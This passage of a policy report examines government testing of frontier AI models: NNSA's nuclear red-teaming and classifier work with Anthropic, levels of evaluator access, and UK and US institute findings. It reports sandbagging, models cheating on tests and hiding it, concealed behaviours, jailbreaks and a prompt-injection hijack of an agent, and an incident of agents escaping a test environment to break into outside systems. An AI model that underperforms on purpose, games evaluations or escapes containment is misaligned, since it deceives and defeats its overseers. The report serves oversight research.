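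NNSA's red-teamers looked for ways people could misuse Claude to help develop weapons. Anthropic didn't disclose what they found or specify in its public account whether they tested Claude with its normal safeguards or with reduced ones. Without that detail, even someone who saw the results couldn't tell whether they reflected Claude's refusals or its underlying knowledge.

Newer models soon overtook the ones that NNSA examined in 2024, so the agency needed to be able to repeat the tests quickly.

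### The order to build a permanent testing program

President Biden ordered NNSA to develop that ability in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25. The text, from the White House (2024), gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the capability for "rapid systematic testing" of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The department was to act mainly through NNSA, in close coordination with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the NSA. The program would need:

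- computer systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether they belonged to the government, had open weights or were a company's private property.

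Within 180 days, the department had to use this system to evaluate a frontier model, finishing within 30 days after NNSA received the model at the right classification level. It would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and it imitates what a capable adversary might do with an open or stolen model.

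The department had to send the president an assessment within 270 days and every year after that. The assessment would summarize each evaluation, judge whether the testing methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action, which could include whatever was necessary to stop a model from disclosing Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described NNSA's role as leading nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole US government.

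Testing for nuclear risks was further along than classified testing for biological and chemical risks, for which Biden asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project. But nothing in the nuclear tasks required a developer to give NNSA a model, and the 30-day clock started when NNSA received one. The deadlines fell in February, April and July 2025, after Biden had left office, so a new administration would decide how seriously to take them.

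### Turning secret knowledge into a shareable tool

The testing continued after the change of president. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that separates concerning nuclear conversations from benign ones. The classifier monitors how people use Claude rather than measuring what Claude knows about weapons.

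NNSA and Anthropic built it in stages:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for about a year.
2. Drawing on what they had learned, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
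4. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of similar ones, some concerning and some benign.
5. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
6. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Synthetic prompts let Anthropic and NNSA test the tool together without sharing confidential information. Real conversations would have been the most realistic test, but Anthropic had promised its users privacy and didn't want to give their chats to a weapons agency. NNSA couldn't give Anthropic secret examples of what a bomb-maker would need to ask.

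The list of indicators is the part of this process that matters most to the argument for testing. It gave Anthropic usable knowledge that only the government had, or at least that only the government could confirm. NNSA needed to tell Anthropic which topics to look out for, but didn't need to explain why they were a concern.

The classifier may also be least reliable on the most sensitive subjects. Some indicators might reveal a secret just by appearing on the list, because they would show an outsider which obscure problem matters in building a bomb. NNSA would have to leave those out or describe them vaguely. People without clearances can't check whether the classifier has this weakness.

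It is also unclear whether Anthropic needed NNSA's help to build the classifier. If NNSA could safely show the list to a private company, perhaps a good physicist could have written most of it from public books. Outside experts could test this by building a classifier from open sources and running both on the same prompts, but neither organization has reported such a comparison. The project therefore shows that government knowledge can reach a developer through testing, but not how much better the resulting safeguard is than one built from open sources.

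### What the test results imply

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the classifier was tested on more than 300 synthetic prompts. According to Anthropic, it caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier labeled the remaining 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign.

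Anthropic didn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, but anyone can calculate this from the percentages. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall error rate must equal 5.2 percent of p:

0.052 × p = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, so p ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning, which in a set of 300 is roughly 220 concerning prompts and 80 benign ones. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 71 to 75 percent.

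Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged a fraction f of benign conversations, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 80 independent tries would be (1 − f)^80. That chance stays above 5 percent, the usual statistical cutoff, until f reaches about 3.7 percent, so a perfect score on the 80 prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly that much.

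Even a much lower false-positive rate could be a problem, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In every 100,000 conversations, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the concerning one and would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct.

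These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published the real ones, and the answer changes greatly with the assumptions. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, such as reactors or cancer treatment. A classifier that sometimes stumbles on those may never flag a conversation about a cake recipe. The last row of this table assumes that 100 conversations in every 100,000 concern nuclear subjects and that all the false alarms come from those:

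| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent of all benign conversations | about 4,000 | about 1 in 4,200 |
| 1 percent of all benign conversations | about 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 percent of benign nuclear conversations, no others | about 1 | about half |

A tool whose flags are right half the time would be very useful to a company's investigators, but one that is right once in a thousand flags would overwhelm them unless something else sorted the flags first. The published test can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic would need about 300,000 benign test conversations with no false alarms to show, with the same statistical confidence, that false alarms affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations.

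The detection rate rests on more prompts, but it doesn't show how often a persistent user would escape notice. Someone who finds wording that the classifier misses can keep using it, so repeated attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 5.2 percent miss rate would mean that a person who tried three times would escape notice every time only about once in 7,000 cases. Skilled people would also disguise their purpose in ways that the synthetic prompts may not have covered. Anthropic improved the classifier over several rounds of testing but didn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones that had already guided the improvements. Reusing those prompts would inflate the detection rate. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

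### How the classifier did on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental part of its monitoring. It reported that real conversations were more complicated and surprising than the synthetic ones, but the classifier still performed well.

The classifier soon produced false alarms when events in the Middle East, probably the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, put nuclear weapons in the news. It flagged conversations from people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic had earlier taken the lack of false alarms in the synthetic test to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussion, but the test's 80 or so benign examples had left out conversations about nuclear news.

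A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, correctly identified these cases as harmless by reviewing many flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to a nuclear weapon may look suspicious by itself, but alongside hundreds of similar questions from the same week, it looks like interest in current events.

This is a sensible way to handle rare dangers. If the second step dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms in the 1-in-1,000 example above, about 10 would remain for each real case, few enough for people to check by hand. But the second step can also dismiss real cases, and someone seeking weapons information might try to pass off their questions as discussion of the news. Anthropic published no figures on how often the second step was right or how many conversations the classifier flagged in total.

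As evidence that the classifier could detect real misuse, Anthropic described a routine exercise in which its own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged them. This was a fairer test than the synthetic set because the red-teamers hadn't designed their prompts around the classifier. But they were still Anthropic employees simulating misuse. The company reported no case in which the classifier had exposed an actual attempt to build a weapon, though there may have been no such attempts.

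### The case against nuclear testing of chatbots

WIRED published the skeptics' case in October 2025. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, and states, most recently North Korea, have built bombs without a chatbot's help. Outsiders also can't check the results meant to show that the testing works.

An experiment in the 1960s supports the skeptics' point about the age of the science. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. If the public sources of the 1960s were enough for them, a lack of knowledge may not be what stops most would-be bomb-makers today.

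Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops also held that the main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material. The amounts involved are small enough to carry. International rules require the strictest protection for 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. But only states and a few facilities have such material, and they keep it behind guards, barriers and alarms. The forum concluded that testing and strengthening security at those sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

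This criticism most weakens the idea that a weapons classifier covers nuclear risk as a whole. The experts said the two worst outcomes were theft of enough material for a bomb and sabotage that causes a massive release of radiation. They thought AI might help attackers collect public details about a site and spot its weaknesses, plan a complex attack, or deceive its staff with convincing messages. Someone preparing a theft would ask about transport schedules, building layouts and guards' routines rather than bomb physics. NNSA's indicators concern weapons development and are meant to allow discussion of nuclear energy, so they might miss such a person altogether.

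Defenders of the testing can reply that building a working weapon takes more than old science. The Livermore team produced only a paper design. A program that has fissile material must still solve practical problems in metalworking, explosives and electronics, and a model that corrected the program's mistakes could save it years. North Korea succeeded without AI, but AI could still affect how quickly states succeed and how many do. A useful trial would measure how much faster a team works with the model than without it, and NNSA is one of the few organizations that could judge the results. Testing a model also costs little compared with the harm that even one more nuclear state could do.

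Heidy Khlaaf argued in the WIRED article that if Claude's training data never contained nuclear secrets, NNSA's failure to extract any wouldn't show that its questions were thorough. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI companies' power.

The *Progressive* case provides part of an answer, because it shows that someone can assemble sensitive information from public pieces. A model might do so without having seen a classified document, and later models will be better at it than Claude 3 Sonnet was. But Khlaaf's objection still applies to a clean result. Planting a known flaw for the testers to find would help, and NNSA is unusually well placed to do it. It could fine-tune a copy of a model on real Restricted Data inside a classified facility, then see whether red-teamers notice the change without being told about it. Biden's memorandum provided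 for both fine-tuning and the use of Restricted Data in tests, though it didn't ask for this check.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. NNSA has a good legal reason not to publish a list of correct answers, but it could safely release other information, such as how many models it has tested, how long each test took, and whether any developer made changes as a result. Cleared reviewers outside NNSA could also check its methods. For now, the public has only Anthropic's word that the red-teaming was useful and figures from a test that Anthropic designed with NNSA's help. Both organizations had reasons to present the partnership as a success.

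### What happened to the program and the tool

Anthropic wanted other companies to use the classifier and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Five months later, the forum's January 2026 report on nuclear security linked to Anthropic's work as an example of how developers might use classifiers, but it named no other company that had adopted the tool. The forum said its future work might include ways to evaluate models without sensitive or classified information. Such tests would be easier for every developer to use, but they would omit the secret information that had made NNSA's help necessary.

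The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic then put the partnership at risk. In late February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology," but didn't say whether it would treat testing Claude for dangers differently from using Claude for its own work (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute was over military uses of AI and had nothing to do with the nuclear tests, but a testing program that depends on goodwill between an agency and a company can suffer when the two fall out over something else.

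In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ended NNSA's public instructions by rescinding Biden's memorandum, which had set deadlines for nuclear evaluations and required a yearly assessment for the president. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI. The public text of the new memorandum does not direct any agency to test frontier models for nuclear or radiological risk. Most of its provisions on testing concern whether AI systems are reliable and secure enough for the government to use. It tells the Energy Department and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming, but the stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and other attacks.

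Nuclear-risk testing may have continued under other arrangements. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain instructions that the public text lacks. The new memorandum also lets agencies grant temporary exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements" when they would otherwise have to end a company's contract. NNSA's laboratories belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments. Testing through these routes could cover models from several developers, whereas the published work with NNSA involved only Anthropic's.

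On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system set up with Amazon Web Services, which it described as the first to receive enterprise authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data. Its first use is for the agency's share of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in its own research. A system of this kind could also host frontier models for testing, as Biden's memorandum envisaged, but NNSA didn't announce that purpose.

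Anthropic's system cards show how little of the nuclear testing reaches the public. In the card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, the company said it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and relied on NNSA, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic didn't publish the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The table of contents lists that section and the next as starting on the same page, so it is at most a page long. The biological evaluations take up about a dozen pages.

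Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 listed chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but no nuclear section. The weapons thresholds in its summary also covered only chemical and biological weapons. The card described the most capable model Anthropic had trained, far more capable than those NNSA had examined in 2024. The missing section doesn't prove that nuclear testing had stopped, since NNSA could have tested the model without the card having a section on it.

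## What evaluators are given and what each kind of access can show

Government "access" to a frontier model can mean an account on a public website, a private connection to an unreleased model, permission to retrain that model, or working in the developer's offices with its internal files. Announcements often leave out which kind of access evaluators had. Public accounts of NNSA's testing, for example, leave out whether its red-teamers had the ordinary Claude or a version with reduced safeguards, and testing each would show different things.

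Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model it opens to testers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took its categories from software testing and set off the current debate about how much access auditors need. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs through an interface and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers inspect and change the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the signals that pass between its layers as it works). The paper also names "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's documents, data and test results.

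These labels don't show whether a model's safeguards are in place, which matters a great deal to governments. Someone who can only type questions has black-box access, whether the model is an ordinary chatbot or a version with every safeguard removed.

### From the public product to the developer's files

Anyone with an account can test the public product. Such tests show what ordinary users can get from the system with its refusals, filters and usage limits in place, but not what the model could do without them. The usage limits may also leave testers with too few runs for reliable statistics, and testers discover any danger only after the public has the model.

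A developer can instead let testers query an early version through a private interface. UK AISI already has this kind of access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Testers can find out whether that version will do something dangerous on request, while the developer still has time to act. They can't try every input, so they will miss a backdoor if they never type the phrase that triggers it.

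Testing a model with reduced safeguards shows how much harm it could do if someone got past its protections. The developer may provide a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or may switch off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Testers also need the protected model to find out how hard its protections are to defeat. For these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and lists of known weaknesses.

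A model that never refuses may still conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could cause this by accident if they train a model only to stop refusing openly, because it may learn to give poor answers instead. A low score on a reduced-safeguard model could then reflect a remaining tendency to withhold help rather than a lack of ability.

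A model's written reasoning can help testers tell whether a vague answer reflects a lack of knowledge. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let testers read the full text where the public sees only a summary. If the steps contain a correct method, the model has the knowledge even though its answer is vague. But the reasoning isn't a complete record. UK AISI looked for cheating, in which a model completes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, and found attempts by every model it checked. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and they didn't reliably report it when asked.

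Testers who can fine-tune a model can learn what a thief, or a customer allowed to customize it, could get it to do. In experiments on models that had learned to underperform, Taylor and colleagues restored full performance by training on a single correct example of the task. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, because fine-tuning can also teach new abilities. Testers who see a score jump therefore may not know whether they uncovered an ability or created one. This is a problem if they want to know whether a model was sandbagging, but less of one if they want to know what a thief could do with it, since the thief could give it the same training.

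Access to the weights lets testers look for knowledge or habits that safety training has suppressed in the model's outputs. They can read the activations, trace which internal features drive an answer, and alter those features to see what changes. They don't always need a copy of the weights, because a developer can offer an interface that runs any calculation on the weights while keeping them on its own servers. Testers still have to work out what the internal signals mean, which is often the hardest part. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full white-box access, so nearly all the evidence about the value of such access comes from open models.

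Training records and internal test results give evaluators information they can't get from the model itself. They can show whether the answers to a test were in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless. They can also show which dangers the developer never tested for and how much effort it put into testing for the others. They can't reveal an ability that nobody tested, and outsiders have to trust that the files are complete. Some developers give assurances instead of the files. OpenAI, for example, told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

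### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model's score depends on elicitation, or how testers set up the task. Suppose a tester tries three setups for a hacking task, and the model succeeds in 5, 12 and 20 percent of attempts. The tester will report 20 percent, but a fourth setup might reach 40, so the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes the same point about harmful behavior. Testers who only write prompts learn the worst behavior they managed to provoke, but the model may be capable of worse. Letting them alter the model gives a more cautious estimate, because the success of some alterations tends to correlate with the success of prompts the testers hadn't tried.

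Chance can also hide an ability. Take a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts. The probability that 10 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so most testers who ran the task ten times would report no success. Someone who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.95^100 chance of succeeding at least once, which is about 99.4 percent. Rarer abilities are much easier to miss:

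| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent | almost none |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent |

After 300 failures in a row, a tester can be fairly confident that the success rate with that setup is below 1 percent. But if the true rate were 0.1 percent, an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

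This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in works, but someone with 100 recipes for a nerve agent, 5 of them correct, has to find out which ones work, and each trial uses up materials and risks poisoning or arrest. A low success rate is therefore more worrying for cyberattacks than for weapons that are hard to test.

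Grey-box access can reduce the number of runs testers need. If the dangerous answer is a single word with a 5 percent chance of appearing, testers can read that chance from the model's probabilities even if the word never appears in ten runs. This works less well for a long task with many routes to success, where testers still have to let the model attempt the task.

Cheating is an exception to the lower-bound rule. A model that finds the answer key or exploits a bug in the scoring program gets a score above its real ability. Testers have to check how it succeeded before they count the success.

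### Time, tools and the version tested

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In such a short time, testers can run existing methods and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests for that model or repeat ones that broke. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one tested.

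Testers also need enough computing power. If one attempt at a simulated break-in takes eight hours, 300 attempts take 2,400 hours, or 100 days for a single copy of the model. To finish in a week, testers would need about 15 copies running day and night. A developer can therefore weaken a test as much by limiting requests as by allowing too little time.

The tools a model can use may matter as much as the model itself. A model that can only describe an attack in text may be able to carry it out if given a command line, passwords and an internet connection. eWeek notes that any British testing law would have to specify whether evaluations cover only the base model or an agent with such tools. Some tests, such as those on nuclear weapons, also require staff with security clearances.

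Testers may also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many systems at once, including early copies, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders can infer little about the others from a favorable result for the flagship model. Because developers also keep changing their systems, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested, a pattern in its outputs that they could later compare with the deployed version. Models sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently in it, which makes a reassuring result less trustworthy. However, Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, described test scenarios that models couldn't reliably tell from real use.

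### Whether an interface is enough for an audit

Companies have long preferred to let auditors see only inputs and outputs. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated. They argued that auditors who can only query a model must guess which inputs matter, can't study the model separately from its filters, and can wrongly conclude that it lacks a flaw because it passes a test. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it.

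*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets and tests what the system does in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it may seem. Since then, several groups have studied this question by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing who could find it.

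UK AISI researchers ran one such test with colleagues from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five versions of an open model. Two were sandbaggers that performed badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to create false leads. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours between them, or roughly a full-time week each, to find the sandbaggers. Outside evaluators have had a similar amount of time with some frontier models.

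The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and trying new prompts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, the blue team found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

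The result is strong evidence against relying on conversation alone when someone has deliberately hidden an ability, but weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the red team trained its models to deceive. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, aren't enough to estimate a detection rate. For governments, the most useful finding is probably that a little fine-tuning restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. Officials assessing how dangerous a model could be need to see its full performance, whether or not they can prove it was hiding anything.

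Background information can matter as much as depth of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favored a particular party. Five interface-based techniques never detected this, even when auditors knew what triggered the behavior. The auditors made progress only once they knew whom the model favored, and even then some ordinary models also gave answers that looked loyal. A developer's training records might supply that kind of clue, unless the developer planted the loyalty.

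Internal access can also show that a clean test result was misleading. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for bias by adjusting a concept inside the model and checking whether its decisions changed. This often revealed substantial bias where an input-and-output test had shown little, and a different interface-based test later supported the finding.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AuditBench* (2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without access to the model's internals. It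 used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations did worse, and one meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

The same opening-and-continue method did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the openings itself. Most of the gain therefore came from better elicitation rather than deeper access. That supports giving testers more time and better tools, but it doesn't show that internal access is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent then ignored or misread, and a human specialist might have used it better. Results also depended heavily on how the models had learned their hidden behaviors. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned them from written descriptions, even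 after the most thorough training against confession. On models that had learned them from example conversations, that training mostly removed the tool's advantage.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off directly. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The best use of resources depended on the task:

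| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger auditors |
| Catching a developer that reports a model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detecting lies | Four open language models | The first step into the internal layers, with modest gains from more queries and larger auditors |

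Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another, for example by asking for more queries or computing power if a company refuses to show a model's internals. *Expanding External Access* is more doubtful about such substitutions, because a backdoor may be very hard to find through an interface, whatever documents come with it. Both can be right, since more queries help measure behavior that appears in ordinary answers but may never reveal a trigger that testers don't know about.

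The middle row of the table also shows a weakness in the argument for black-box audits. An interface shows what a system does in practice only if the developer returns its real answers. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers for that task, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. Still, the result suggests the case for internal access is strongest where a government has reason to distrust the developer.

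### Why developers limit access, and the proposed answers

Theft is the developers' most serious concern. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because a tester could remove safety training or plant a backdoor. It rates querying among the least risky, but even querying lets a rival collect answers to train an imitation.

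The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute, published this paper with funding from Google after consulting 39 experts. The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. It considers only private evaluators. A government tester may have better-guarded buildings than a small nonprofit, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies.

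Developers worry that access could expose trade secrets even if nobody steals the weights. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest tester could also use a model with reduced safeguards to help with a real cyberattack. Long evaluations take up employees' time and may delay a release. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, AI companies are also reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The officials with the most power to act on a bad result may therefore find it hardest to get voluntary access.

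Most proposals let testers work on a model without taking it away. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run approved tools on them remotely. It can also have testers work on its premises, on monitored computers that can't export files, or give them accounts that expire automatically. For its testing, NNSA instead brought Claude into a government system that protected the testers' secrets. Brundage and colleagues want secure facilities to protect the tests from the developer as well, since a company that can watch an evaluation could prepare its next model for the same questions.

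Secure enclaves could keep a government's test questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the government. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip where a program can process data that the machine's owner can't read. In principle, both sides could put their material in, and only the agreed results would come out. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The technology still needs to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on it for large models.

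*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that developers can already use existing interfaces and legal agreements to offer fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed accounts of their own tests, in addition to reduced-safeguard models and written reasoning. This would cover most of what proved useful in the experiments for testing dangerous capabilities, but it would help less in exposing a backdoor or a dishonest developer.

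Better security won't settle who decides what testers may look at. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Even though they were working on site, they couldn't query the main model involved in the break-in.

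## What government testers have found and what followed

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It and CAISI have described only some of their work in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Much of the recent evidence is British because CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing. How strongly these findings support government testing depends on whether the developer or a private evaluator would have found the same things. Their practical value depends on what the developer or the government did about them.

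### The first joint tests in 2024

On November 19, 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second, of OpenAI's o1, followed on December 18. The testers had early access to both models and examined their skills in biology, hacking and software development.

o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking exercises, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent. That difference of four exercises could easily be due to chance. The American testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals) that were already public.

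A private evaluator could have found all this with the same exercises and jailbreaks, and so could anyone with an account once the models were on sale. Anthropic had released its model four weeks before the institutes published their report on it, and OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks before the report on o1. The reports described no changes that either company made because of the tests. The tests were probably most valuable as practice, since both institutes learned to run a joint test on a developer's schedule.

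### Weak safeguards and quick repairs in 2025

The clearest case of government testing leading to a fix came the next year. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. It found two security flaws. An attacker could have combined them with hidden text that misdirected the agent, taken over the agent's session, and acted as the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

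UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, retrained some classifiers and adjusted how it enforced its rules. Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers and found several ways to disguise a harmful request. One was general enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its system instead of patching it. UK AISI and the companies described this work in September 2025.

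Both developers' own red teams had missed these weaknesses, so a second team of testers clearly helped. It is less clear that this team had to come from a government, because the testers had inside information about the safeguards and nobody gave a private team the same material for comparison. The accounts of the repairs also come mainly from the developers themselves. Systems remained vulnerable after the repairs. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work across many different requests.

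Some government testing needs no cooperation from developers. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, reported a finding on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Anyone can open an account with all four. If GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts, a journalist or a university could repeat their work. Their finding would then be a reason for the government to employ skilled testers, but not for developers to give them special access. The 2025 work is better evidence for special access, because the testers knew where to look from inside information.

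### GPT-6.2 Astra and the hardened network

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish an attack of this kind, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the network had no active defenses.

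UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. UK AISI therefore didn't know whether anyone could break in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

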